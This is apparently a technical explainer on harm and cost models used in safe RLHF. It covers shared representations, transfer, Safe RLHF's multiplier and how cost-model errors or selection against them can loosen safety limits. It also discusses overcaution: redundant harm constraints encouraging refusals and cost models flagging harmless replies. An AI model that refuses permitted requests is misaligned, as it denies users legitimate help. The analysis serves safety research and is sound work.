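# Shared representations in harm and cost models: transfer, interference and the accuracy of safety cost estimates

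## Harm predictors and the layers they can share

A harm predictor is a model that scores a text for one or more kinds of harm. Companies use harm predictors to filter what people post and what chatbots answer. Developers also use them to train language models. The harm predictor scores each response the language model generates, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to keep that score low. A harm predictor used this way is called a cost model. Its counterpart, the reward model, scores how good a response is.

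Many texts are harmful in more than one way. Suppose a chatbot drafts this message for an angry user: "I know you're at 14 Alder Road. Lock your door tonight." The message threatens someone and reveals their home address. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of question-and-answer pairs with safety labels, lists violence and privacy violation as separate entries among 14 categories of harm, and one pair can carry several labels. BeaverTails-V, a later dataset for images and text, similarly puts intimidation under psychological harm and the disclosure of personal information under privacy invasion, according to the categories reproduced in *ProGuard* (2025).

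A designer who wants both a threat score and a privacy score for a message can train one network to produce both, or a separate network for each. There is some reason to expect the two tasks to help each other. *Calling the Bluff* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a chat about swatting, which means sending armed police to someone's home with a false emergency report. In that chat, "got his addy" discloses a location and "gonna send a wellness check" announces the attack, and the chat's severity depends on both. Learning to detect addresses should therefore help a network detect threats. But other pairs of harms have little in common. In the BeaverTails labels, discrimination and hate speech have a correlation of 0.408, while animal abuse and misinformation have none. The question is when sharing a network makes harm scores more accurate, when it makes them less accurate, and what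 that means for language models trained against the scores.

### From a text to a score

A harm predictor has two parts. The backbone turns the text into a list of numbers, usually a few thousand of them, known as features. The head is the small part at the end that turns the features into one score. The simplest head multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

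Here $h$ is the list of features, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant.

Training reduces a loss, a number that grows as the scores move away from the labels. For each weight in the network, the gradient of the loss measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each training step moves the weights a small distance against the gradient. The gradient passes through the head into the backbone, so a task's labels change both the features and how the head combines them. If two tasks share a backbone, training on each one changes the features the other depends on.

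Developers usually build the backbone from a pretrained language model, which has already learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a large amount of text. The model's last layer converts features into one number for every token in the vocabulary. To turn the model into a scorer, the developer replaces that layer with a linear layer that takes the features at the last token of the prompt and response and produces a single output (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as the most common design for reward models. Llama 3.1 8B, the guide's example, produces 4,096 features per token, so the new head has about 4,096 weights, compared with billions in the backbone. Nearly everything the scorer can detect in a text comes from the backbone, which learned much of it before anyone supplied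 harm labels.

The labels themselves come in two forms. An annotator can mark a single text as harmful or harmless, and the loss then compares the mark with the predicted probability. Or the annotator can compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the worse one. For comparisons the standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the probability that one item beats another. Lambert derives the reward model's loss from it. For harm scores, where a higher score means more harm, the probability that response $A$ is worse than response $B$ to the prompt $x$ is

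$$P(A \text{ worse than } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(s(x,A) - s(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and the loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(s(x, y_{\text{worse}}) - s(x, y_{\text{milder}})\big)$$

Suppose the predictor gives the Alder Road message a score of 2.0 and a rude but harmless alternative 0.5, and the annotator picked the Alder Road message as worse. The difference is 1.5, $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the annotator had picked the other response, the same scores would give a loss of about 1.70. The gradient with respect to the difference would also be larger in magnitude, 0.82 instead of 0.18, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most influence on training.

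The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give exactly the same loss, and the comparisons don't determine where zero lies. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note that the constant that can be added to both scores can even vary from prompt to prompt. They wanted to combine the scores of several reward models, which makes no sense if each has its own zero, so they added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. A cost model needs a meaningful zero for a different reason, to separate safe responses from unsafe ones, and its loss has an extra term to set it.

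### Five arrangements

Designers can share anything from nothing at all to the score itself. In order of increasing sharing, the main arrangements are these:

1. Separate models from different pretraining runs. The threat predictor and the privacy predictor have no weights in common and no common ancestor. This is expensive, and the clearest example comes from research on reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times per task. That gave them 25 reward models for every task and size.

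2. Separate models fine-tuned from one pretrained model. Each predictor starts as a copy of the same weights, and training then changes each copy independently. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) uses this arrangement to get one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness out of a single pretrained backbone.

3. Separate heads on a frozen backbone. The backbone's weights stay fixed and only the heads learn. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, first tune a model for images and text on safety judgments, then freeze it and train light heads for the level of risk and the category of harm. Outside the harm setting, *IntelliAsk* (2026) pairs a frozen 20-billion-parameter language model with one trainable head per objective to score research questions.

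4. Separate heads on a jointly trained backbone. All the tasks adjust the backbone together, and each has its own head. OpenAI's moderation model, which Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe, has eight small heads on one transformer, for categories such as violence, self-harm and harassment.

5. One scalar score for all harms. The backbone and the head are both common property, and the output is a single number. The mixed reward model in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained on both kinds of preference at once, belongs here.

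Markov and colleagues found that eight separate heads caused less interference between categories than one deeper head with eight outputs, and used fewer parameters. Both designs used a shared backbone, so we cannot infer from this result whether eight separate backbones would have done better.

Separately fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model can still share biases from pretraining, even though no weight in one copy affects the other. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten open reward models built on either Llama or Gemma, two families of language model. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "love". The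 team then trained its own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same preference data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. On a second dataset, mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. These experiments concern values in reward models, not harm categories, but a threat predictor and a privacy predictor that start from the same pretrained model presumably also inherit common biases.

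Ordinary accuracy figures would hardly show this. Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 large reward models for summaries averaged 69.3% accuracy on validation data, with a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. Their scores differed on text unlike the training data, and they differed more between models from different pretraining runs than between models from the same run.

### What the joint loss implies

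Write $\theta$ for the weights of the backbone and $\phi_k$ for the weights of the head for harm $k$. With $K$ harms, the loss for training them together is a weighted sum, which Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, give in this general form:

$$L(\theta, \phi_1, \dots, \phi_K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, L_k(\theta, \phi_k)$$

$L_k$ is the loss on the labels for harm $k$, and $w_k$ sets how much that harm counts. Researchers typically set every $w_k$ to 1. Taking gradients shows where the tasks meet:

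$$\nabla_{\phi_k} L = w_k \nabla_{\phi_k} L_k, \qquad \nabla_{\theta} L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \nabla_{\theta} L_k$$

The threat head appears in only one term of the summed loss, so privacy labels don't contribute directly to its gradient. The backbone appears in every term, so its update combines the gradients from all the tasks, even when two of them oppose each other (gradient conflict). Privacy labels therefore change the threat head's input features by changing the backbone.

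Now freeze the backbone at some fixed $\theta_0$. The loss becomes $\sum_k w_k L_k(\theta_0, \phi_k)$, a sum in which each term has its own variables and shares none with the others. Minimising the sum is the same as minimising each term alone:

$$\min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K} \sum_k w_k L_k(\theta_0, \phi_k) = \sum_k w_k \min_{\phi_k} L_k(\theta_0, \phi_k)$$

Heads on a frozen backbone cannot improve or degrade one another, so the threat head comes out the same whether or not the developer trains a privacy head beside it.

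Freezing the shared backbone keeps the tasks separate only if their heads are also independent. The heads must not feed into each other, as they do in Yu and colleagues' system, where one method of predicting the type of harm uses the severity estimate as an input. The training procedure must not link them either, for instance by stopping all the heads when their average performance peaks. Even then, freezing isolates the tasks only from that point on. Wang and colleagues tuned their backbone to generate the safety level and the harm category together before they froze it, so both tasks had already influenced its features.

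Heads on a frozen backbone share every defect of its features. Suppose the backbone produces the same features for "She lives at 14 Alder Road" and "The bakery is at 14 Alder Road". Then any head, whether it predicts privacy harms or threats, must give both sentences the same score, however large it is and however many labels it gets. Identical features are rare in practice, but nearly identical ones are enough to make a distinction hard to learn. *IntelliAsk* pools the features of the last 50 tokens instead of using only the last token's. Using more of the backbone's features in this way can recover some of what the last token's features leave out, but no head can recover information that the backbone has discarded everywhere.

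A misleading feature can also raise several scores at once. When Markov and colleagues tested their moderation model, they found that it gave high scores for both hate and violence to words that might refer to race, such as "black". They wanted it to label "I hate black people" as hateful but not "I hate black cats". Their backbone was jointly trained, so the errors weren't simply inherited from frozen features, and they attributed such errors partly to unbalanced training data. They added synthetic examples and changed the mix of training data, which could change the features themselves. If the backbone had been frozen, each head would have needed its own correction.

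A single scalar score has a limit that no improvement in features can remove. Take two responses to the same prompt. Response $A$ politely supplies a stranger's home address, and response $B$ contains a threat but no private details. Annotators who judge privacy mark $A$ as worse, annotators who judge violence mark $B$ as worse, and both groups are right. One score would have to satisfy $s(A) > s(B)$ and $s(B) > s(A)$. With $\Delta = s(A) - s(B)$, the Bradley-Terry loss on the two labels together is

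$$-\log \sigma(\Delta) - \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

which has its minimum at $\Delta = 0$, where it equals $2 \log 2$, or about 1.39. The best the scorer can do is call the responses equally harmful, which is wrong by either standard. Two heads can bring both losses close to zero, provided the features distinguish the responses. If the dataset held three privacy comparisons of this kind for every violence comparison, the best $\Delta$ would be $\log 3$, about 1.10 in favour of $A$ being worse. The score would then reflect how many labels of each kind the developer happened to collect.

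A single score for overall harm is still possible. The contradiction arises when the training data combine answers to two different questions in one output. Ji and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rank responses by overall harmlessness, so each worker, rather than the loss, weighed one harm against another. Workers agreed on 82% of labels for whether a response was safe but on only 61% of harmlessness rankings. Differences in how workers weighed harms may explain part of that drop, though close calls between similar responses would also lower agreement.

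The alternative is to keep the scores separate and combine them afterwards. *Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the options on one backbone for images and text, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the two objectives and a weighting that varied with the query. On pairs whose labelled scores differed by at least 2, a model with a single output ranked 79.1% correctly by the weighted score. A model that first learned separate scores, then froze those heads and trained a small network to merge them, reached 85.5%. A model that learned the separate scores and the weighted score together reached 96.3%. Part of this large gap may come from supervision, because the two better models also trained on separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels, for which the single-output model has no separate outputs.

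### Positive and negative transfer

To tell whether sharing helped, one needs a model that did not share. The single-task baseline for a harm is a model trained for that harm alone. Let $E_k$ be performance on new data for harm $k$, by a measure where higher is better. Following Mueller and colleagues, the transfer to harm $k$ is

$$T_k = E_k(\theta^{\text{shared}}, \phi_k^{\text{shared}}) - E_k(\theta^{\text{single}}, \phi_k^{\text{single}})$$

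Transfer is positive when $T_k$ is above zero and negative when it is below. Each task has its own $T_k$, so one shared network can show positive transfer on threats and negative transfer on privacy, and an average over harms would hide both.

Mueller and colleagues demonstrated both positive and negative transfer with a standard dataset of clothing images. They split it into two halves of 25,000 images and treated each half as a task. Training on both halves together gave positive transfer to the first, as expected, because the second half is more data of the same kind. When they randomly shuffled the second half's labels, so that there was nothing useful to learn from it, transfer to the first half turned negative.

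A difference between two models counts as transfer only if sharing is the one thing that differs. Both models must use the same labelled examples for harm $k$, and the shared model may add only the other harms' labels. Their backbones must be the same size and start from the same pretrained weights. A separate, practical test fixes the budget for the whole system and compares one large shared model with several small ones. This test is reasonable before deployment, but it mixes the effects of sharing and size.

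Comparisons between single-task and shared models most easily go wrong in tuning. Mueller and colleagues searched for good training settings, ran three random seeds with the settings they chose, and gave both kinds of model the same optimiser and number of steps. They also summed the tasks' gradients instead of averaging them. With ten tasks and plain gradient descent, averaging would cut each task's contribution to the backbone's updates to a tenth, and the shared model could perform worse simply because it had trained less on each task. Repeated seeds matter because the effects can be small. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models varied by 0.7 points even with identical data and settings, so a half-point gain from a single run is weak evidence of a real improvement.

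Yu and colleagues' results show how much conclusions about shared encoders depend on the baseline. Their system predicts the type and severity of harm from one jointly trained encoder. They compared it with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the frozen encoder. With the RoBERTa encoder, their system raised the score for harm type (macro F1, which averages over the categories) from 0.70 to 0.93, but accuracy on severity fell from 0.917 to 0.818. They attribute the fall partly to competition between the two tasks' gradients. That may well be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the probe's encoder never changes and the probe lacks their system's extra modules. They also chose among training runs by performance on harm type, which would favour that task over severity even if the gradients never conflicted. Testing for transfer would require fine-tuning the same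 encoder on the severity labels alone, with settings chosen for severity, and comparing that model with the shared one.

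## How a wrong cost estimate changes the trained model

Some errors in a cost model barely affect the language model trained with it, while others remove the safety limit, depending on how training uses the scores. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adds a cost model and a limit on the average cost, and several later systems modify this method.

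Dai and colleagues fine-tuned the reward model and the cost model from separate copies of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, so helpfulness and harm share no trained weights. Within the cost model, all types of harm share the same weights because the model produces one number for all of them.

### A cost with a meaningful zero

The training data follow the BeaverTails scheme: annotators mark a response safe only if it poses no risk in any of the 14 categories, then rank the responses to each prompt by harmlessness. One training example holds two responses to a prompt $x$, a judgment of which is worse, and a safety label for each response: $s = +1$ for harmful, $s = -1$ for harmless. The loss on that example is

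$$L_C = -\log \sigma\big(C(x, y_{\text{worse}}) - C(x, y_{\text{milder}})\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_{\text{worse}}\, C(x, y_{\text{worse}})\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_{\text{milder}}\, C(x, y_{\text{milder}})\big)$$

The original paper writes this formula's $y_{\text{worse}}$ as $y_w$, for "win". In the reward model's loss, $y_w$ means the better response, so it is easy to reverse the sign by mistake.

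The first term is the Bradley-Terry preference loss, which depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the other two terms are needed to fix the zero point. If the Alder Road message, labelled harmful, scores 2.0 and the rude alternative, labelled harmless, scores 0.5, the preference term is 0.20, as before. The label terms add 0.13 for the Alder Road message and 0.97 for the rude one, whose score is positive despite its harmless label. Lowering both scores by 1 leaves the preference term unchanged but reduces the total of the label terms from 1.10 to 0.79.

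Dai and colleagues show that the label terms are comparisons too. Labeling a response harmful amounts to ranking it as worse than an imaginary response on the border between safe and unsafe, which has a cost of zero and whose content doesn't need to be specified. The Bradley-Terry loss for that ranking is exactly the label term.

### From the cost to the penalty

Ideally every response would have a cost of zero or less. Guaranteeing this for all possible responses is hard with reinforcement learning, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead. For a language model $\pi$, reward $R$ and cost $C$, the problem is

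$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C = \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

The constant $d$ is a safety margin. Dai and colleagues set it to 0 in their first round of training and to 3 in the next two, where the average cost had to be below −3.

To enforce the limit, they subtract the cost from the reward with a weight $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, and adjust that weight as training proceeds:

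1. The language model generates responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model and the cost model score each response.
3. The training algorithm changes the language model's weights to raise $R - \lambda C$, divided by $1 + \lambda$ so that a large multiplier doesn't make the steps too big. A further penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.
4. A running average of the costs gives an estimate $\hat{J}_C$, and the multiplier moves according to

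$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, \hat{J}_C$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size, 0.01 in the first round and 0.04 afterwards. When the average cost is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises and harm costs more. When it is below, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness counts for more. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, and none matched the adjustable one on helpfulness and harmlessness together.

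The multiplier depends on the estimated average cost, so a biased estimate can loosen the limit. Suppose the true average is +0.2, with $d = 0$, and the cost model scores every response 0.3 too low, giving an estimate of −0.1. Starting from $\lambda = 1$ with $\alpha = 0.04$, the next update gives 0.996, when the true average would have given 1.008. If the average cost stayed the same for 100 updates, the multiplier would fall to about 0.71, whereas with the correct average it would rise to nearly 5. The penalty therefore weakens while the language model is exceeding the limit, and starts to rise only once the true average passes +0.3. A margin of $d = 3$ would absorb this error, but it would also make the limit stricter when the estimate is correct.

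A constant bias does no damage in step 3, because subtracting 0.3 from every cost does not change the differences in cost between responses, and those differences determine which responses training makes more likely. The bias affects training only by changing the multiplier, while other errors do so mainly by changing the differences.

### Four kinds of error

The most familiar error is a wrong ranking, in which the cost model scores the more harmful of two responses as less harmful. Training then pushes the language model toward the more harmful response, and a larger multiplier strengthens that push. Pairwise accuracy measures this error directly. In Dai and colleagues' three rounds, the cost models ranked 74% to 76% of test pairs correctly. Some of the misses must come from annotators disagreeing about which response is worse.

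The error in the example above is a shifted threshold. Accuracy on pairs cannot reveal it, because the shift cancels in every comparison, but accuracy on the safe/unsafe labels can. In Dai and colleagues' results, accuracy on pairs rose from 74.5% to 76.1% between the first and second rounds, while accuracy on labels fell from 95.6% to 84.5%. Harder cases may explain the fall, because by the second round the researchers had started writing prompts to attack the model. Label accuracy doesn't show how well a cost model estimates the average cost, however. A model that gets 15% of labels wrong may estimate it well if its errors balance, or badly if most of them are harmful responses with negative scores.

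A missed type of harm is harder to find. Suppose 3% of the test pairs depend on privacy and the cost model cannot detect privacy violations. Its accuracy on those pairs drops from 75% to 50%, or chance, which lowers overall accuracy by only 0.75 points. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models differed by about that much when only the random seed changed. The effect on training is much larger, because a helpful reply that includes someone's home address receives its full reward and no penalty, so training does not discourage the language model from producing more such replies.

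The remaining error grows during training. Suppose ten responses are equally harmful, and the cost model's errors on them are independent with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The response with the lowest score will look about 1.5 points safer than it is, on average. Training favours responses like that one, so a cost model with no bias on the original responses can be badly biased on those of the trained model. Its accuracy on the old test pairs stays the same throughout. (When several predictors make the same mistakes, combining their scores helps less against this.)

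Dai and colleagues guarded against errors in the cost model mainly by repeating the whole process. In each round they collected responses from the latest language model, had people annotate them, and trained a new reward model and cost model. Annotators judged 53.1% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.5% for the model produced after three rounds. Because people made these judgments, the measured improvement cannot be an artefact of errors in the cost model.

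### Does ranking make harmless responses look harmful?

An annotator who ranks two harmless responses must choose one as the more harmful, and the preference term then pushes their scores apart. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that this can push a harmless response above zero. $K$ responses to a prompt form $K(K-1)/2$ pairs but have only $K$ safety labels. With five responses there are two pairs per label, and the ratio grows with $K$.

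Their example fixes the cost of a very safe response at $C_1 = -0.9$. A second response, also labelled safe, is slightly more harmful, and $N$ comparisons show this. They write the part of the loss that depends on its cost $C_2$ as

$$-N \log \sigma(C_2 - C_1) - K \log \sigma(-C_2)$$

With $N = 2K$, the minimum is at about $C_2 = +0.1$, so the cost model would call a safe response unsafe.

The arithmetic is right, but this is not the loss that Dai and colleagues defined. In the original, every comparison carries the safety labels of both responses. A response that appears in $N$ comparisons therefore contributes $N$ label terms, however many responses there are. Replacing $K$ with $N$ and setting the derivative to zero gives

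$$\sigma(C_2) = \sigma(C_1 - C_2), \qquad \text{so} \qquad C_2 = \frac{C_1}{2} = -0.45$$

The second response stays safe.

The same holds for any number of responses, provided the labels and rankings are consistent and each cost can move freely. If the highest cost among the safe responses is above zero, training lowers it until it is below zero. In a comparison with another safe response, the preference term pushes this cost up with a force of at most 0.5, because the other response's cost is no higher, while the label term pushes it down with a force of more than 0.5. Comparisons with unsafe responses also push it down, because Ji and colleagues required annotators to rank harmless responses as less harmful than harmful ones.

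The objection about the sign of the score therefore doesn't apply to the original loss, but the ranking still affects the score's size. The label alone would keep lowering $C_2$, but the comparison holds it at half of $C_1$. These sizes affect the average cost, which controls the multiplier. The objection would apply again if a developer counted each response's label only once. In the example, $C_2$ then crosses zero at about 1.73 pairs per label. The two releases of BeaverTails have about 1.00 and 1.08 pairs per label, but Dai and colleagues collected three to six responses per prompt, and six responses give 2.5 pairs per label.

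*Certifiable Safe RLHF* makes a second argument about the Safe RLHF loss that depends on a reversed sign. Pandit and colleagues take a safe response with a cost of −0.92 and an unsafe one with a cost of 2.61, and report that the loss heavily penalises this correct ordering. But they use $y_w$ for the safe response, while Safe RLHF uses it for the more harmful one. With the original convention, the loss on this pair is only about 0.44.

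A more serious problem in their experiments is that the Safe RLHF cost model scored many harmless responses as harmful. They generated responses to 1,000 prompts with a Safe RLHF language model and compared two cost models' labels with those of human experts. The Safe RLHF cost model labeled only 94 responses as safe, and the experts agreed on 86 of them. Their own cost model labeled 786 as safe, and the experts agreed on 714. The Safe RLHF cost model must therefore have scored at least 628 harmless responses as harmful. Precision, the share of "safe" labels that the experts confirmed, doesn't reveal this difference, because it was 91.5% for the Safe RLHF cost model and 90.8% for the new one.

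Pandit and colleagues attribute much of this to keywords. For example, the Safe RLHF cost model scored a harmless reply as unsafe when it told a novelist that picking a lock without a lockpick isn't realistic and suggested calling a locksmith. This error looks like a defect in the features. A network can't set each text's score independently, so if harmless and harmful texts about locks have similar features, they tend to get similar scores whatever the ratio of pairs to labels. We can't tell from the experiment how much the ranking contributes, because the new cost model also uses a different pretrained model and different training data, 2,500 labelled responses chosen partly to include harmless uses of sensitive words.

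Pandit and colleagues' remedy is to train the cost model on safety labels alone. Dai and colleagues had tried something similar, using the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost, and found that it reduced harm much less effectively than their combined loss. Human judges preferred the responses of Pandit and colleagues' model to those of Safe RLHF for harmlessness in about 59% of comparisons, counting ties as half. But Pandit and colleagues also replaced the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty $\lambda \max(\hat{J}_C, 0)$, so their result does not isolate the effect of the labels.

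The fixed penalty does not protect against a biased cost estimate. The theorem shows that a large enough $\lambda$ keeps the average cost estimated by the cost model within any chosen distance of the limit, but it does not bound the true average. In the example with a true average of +0.2 and an estimate of −0.1, the fixed penalty is zero from the first step, while Safe RLHF's multiplier would take about 250 updates to halve.

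### One total or a limit for each harm

A single total can also hide a violation when every score is correct. Suppose a designer limits the total cost of two harms to zero, and a language model averages −2 on harm A and +1 on harm B. The total is −1, which meets the limit even though B would exceed a limit of zero on its own. With $\alpha = 0.04$ and a starting multiplier of 1, the next update lowers the multiplier to 0.96, which weakens the penalty on B. If each harm had its own multiplier and a limit of zero, A's multiplier would fall to 0.92 and B's would rise to 1.04.

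Dai and colleagues don't add harms together in this way, since they label a response unsafe if it violates any one category. But their limit applies to the average cost across responses. If 90% of responses cost −2 and the other 10% are privacy violations at +5, the average is −1.3. A separate privacy limit helps only if prompts where privacy never comes up don't dominate its average.

Separate limits need a separate score for each harm, and an underestimate in any one score can let the trained model exceed the limit on that harm. Separate limits can also make training harder, a problem that Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied in simulated robots in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They measure the cosine of the angle between the gradients of two costs with respect to the robot controller's weights. They call two constraints redundant if the cosine is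 above a chosen positive value and conflicting if it is below a chosen negative one. Gradient conflict inside a shared harm predictor instead concerns the predictor's weights.

Redundant constraints penalise the same danger more than once and make the trained model too cautious. In a language model, limits on threats and on harassment might both penalise the same sentence and so encourage refusals. Conflicting constraints can keep the model near its starting point. For example, a limit on medical misinformation might favour a detailed answer about an overdose, while a limit on self-harm favours a vague one.

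Yao and colleagues' method, GradS, goes through the constraints in random order and adds each one's gradient to a list unless it is redundant or conflicts with those already there. It then picks one gradient from the list at random and scales it by the share of constraints whose gradients are on the list. Because the order changes at every step, a constraint left out once can be included later.

The robots earned rewards for following a circular path or reaching a goal, with limits on crossing a boundary or colliding, on going too fast and, in the harder tasks, on going too slowly. For a simulated car on the circular path with all three limits, averaged over four training algorithms, the results were:

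| Treatment of the constraints | Reward | Worst cost (limit = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| All weighted equally | 22.3 | 2.94 |
| Only the most violated | 4.7 | 2.73 |
| One chosen at random | 213.0 | 1.44 |
| GradS | 197.4 | 0.72 |

The gains were less consistent when the two limits were largely redundant. For a ball on the same path, GradS got a reward of 250, compared with 238 for equal weights, but its cost was slightly higher (1.10 compared with 1.03). The simulator gave exact costs, whereas a language model's costs are estimates. Two harm scores that rely on the same mistaken feature could produce similar gradients and look redundant only because they share that error.

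*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies separate limits to a language model without training it. The system checks each finished response against a list of scores in order of priority. The first score above its threshold triggers a fallback, such as refusing to answer or adding a warning about uncertainty. Each fallback has a budget for its expected cost to the provider. When refusals have a fixed cost, the budget limits how often the system refuses but does not directly limit how much harm gets through.

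The method sets the thresholds one after another on calibration examples. Lowering a threshold catches more responses but uses more of its fallback's budget, so the method chooses roughly the lowest threshold that the budget allows. This corrects for a constant shift in a score. If a harm score is 0.3 too low on every response, the chosen threshold is also 0.3 lower, and the decisions stay the same. Safe RLHF has no such correction, because its boundary stays at the cost model's own zero plus a preset margin. Calibration cannot recover a harm that the score misses. If a score is no different for responses that violate privacy, no threshold can separate them from other responses.

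Joshi and colleagues tested the method on about 30,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of responses with safety labels, using two safety scores and one uncertainty score. The method kept all three risks close to their budgets. The responses it let through had a lower cost than those let through by a standard method that corrects for testing many thresholds at once. The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the calibration examples. It also applies to costs as the system measures them, which in this experiment meant measurements from other models.

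### Sampling error and model error

A finite set of responses gives only an estimate of the average cost, even when the cost model is perfect. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a guarantee against that sampling error. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains on the rest with a deliberately strict limit: the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay below a threshold $\tau$. It then generates responses to the $m$ prompts it set aside and computes an upper bound on the average cost,

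$$U = \bar{c} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $\bar{c}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the measured costs and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If $U$ is at most $\tau$, the method returns the trained model. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. For a chosen $\delta$, the probability of returning a model whose average cost exceeds $\tau$ is at most $\delta$, assuming that the sample mean is normally distributed and that prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in the test.

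The theorem applies to the average of the learned cost, so it does not cover errors in the cost model. In the earlier biased example, the true average is +0.2 and the estimate is −0.1. With 4,000 test prompts, a standard deviation of 2 and $\delta = 0.1$, the margin is about 0.04 and the upper bound is −0.06, so the unsafe model passes a test with a limit of zero. More prompts would shrink the margin and make this wrong result more certain.

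Chittepu and colleagues also leave the safe/unsafe terms out of the cost model's loss and train on comparisons alone. The zero point of the cost scale is then arbitrary, so an average cost below zero need not mean that the responses are safe by any human standard. In 30 trials with $\delta = 0.1$, none of the models that HC-RLHF returned broke the limit, but it was again a limit on the learned cost. In a separate comparison on 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated the HC-RLHF model's response less harmful than a Safe RLHF model's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29. This is evidence of safer responses that doesn't rely on the cost model, but it doesn't test the guarantee.

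*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) bounds the true cost instead. The bound includes a term for the error in learning costs from comparisons, which grows when the trained model gives responses that the comparison data cover poorly. To update the multiplier, the paper's theoretical algorithm collects several human judgments of whether each response from the current model is safe, and converts the share of "unsafe" judgments into a cost. A share of 55% gives a cost of about +0.2. With enough judgments, the bias in the running example would not enter the multiplier's update.

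The bound requires strong assumptions, including that human judgments follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. It grows with the number of possible prompts times the number of possible responses, which is astronomically large for ordinary text. It describes how the error shrinks with more data and does not certify a particular model. Collecting human labels throughout training is expensive, so in their experiments Du and colleagues either fixed the multiplier or updated it with one of Dai and colleagues' cost models. In the second case, the cost model's errors can again affect the multiplier.

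## When learning several harms together reduces error

Human labels are expensive, and the statistical argument for sharing representations is that labels for one harm can partly replace labels for another. This argument predates large language models. Most of its theorems concern linear models, and none of the experiments in this section used harm labels, so it applies to harm predictors only by analogy.

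Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, trained a small network to choose a steering direction from simulated images of a road. Caruana then added eight outputs to the same network, such as the position of the road's left edge and whether the road had one lane or two. Only the extra labels were new, yet the steering error fell by 16% compared with the best single-task network. To check that the content of the extra labels mattered, Caruana shuffled them among the images so that they no longer matched the road shown. The network still had the extra outputs, but the gain disappeared.

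Learning harms together can reduce error by averaging out label mistakes. If labels for threats and for harassment both depend on whether a text is hostile, and annotators make independent mistakes on each, a network that uses one hostility feature for both harms can average over both sets of mistakes. Joint training can also help when a feature is easy to learn from one task and hard to learn from another, which Caruana calls eavesdropping. For example, the examples labeled for threats may include too few addresses for the backbone to learn to recognize them. If it learns this from the examples labeled for privacy, the threat head can use the same feature.

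The gains varied by task. When Caruana trained a network to predict what a robot would sense after moving 1, 2, 4 or 8 metres, sharing reduced the error by 10.9% at 8 metres. It raised the error by 2.7% at 1 metre, but that increase was not statistically significant. Caruana conjectured that harder tasks gain most, and that this may worsen performance on easier ones.

Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, turned the idea into a formula. With $K$ related tasks, the number of labels each task needs for good performance on new data grows as

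$$a + \frac{b}{K}$$

Here $a$ is the number of labels a task would need if the right features were already known, and $b$ measures the complexity of the feature sets the network could learn. Suppose $a$ is 100 and $b$ is 10,000, ignoring constants. Learning one harm alone then takes 10,100 labels. Learning fourteen together takes about 814 labels per harm, or 11,400 in total, about 13% more than for one harm alone.

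A pretrained backbone already has many useful features, so $b$ is smaller. If $b$ were 500, a harm learned alone would need 600 labels, and each of the fourteen learned together would need about 136. Sharing would still help, but it would save far fewer labels than with a larger $b$.

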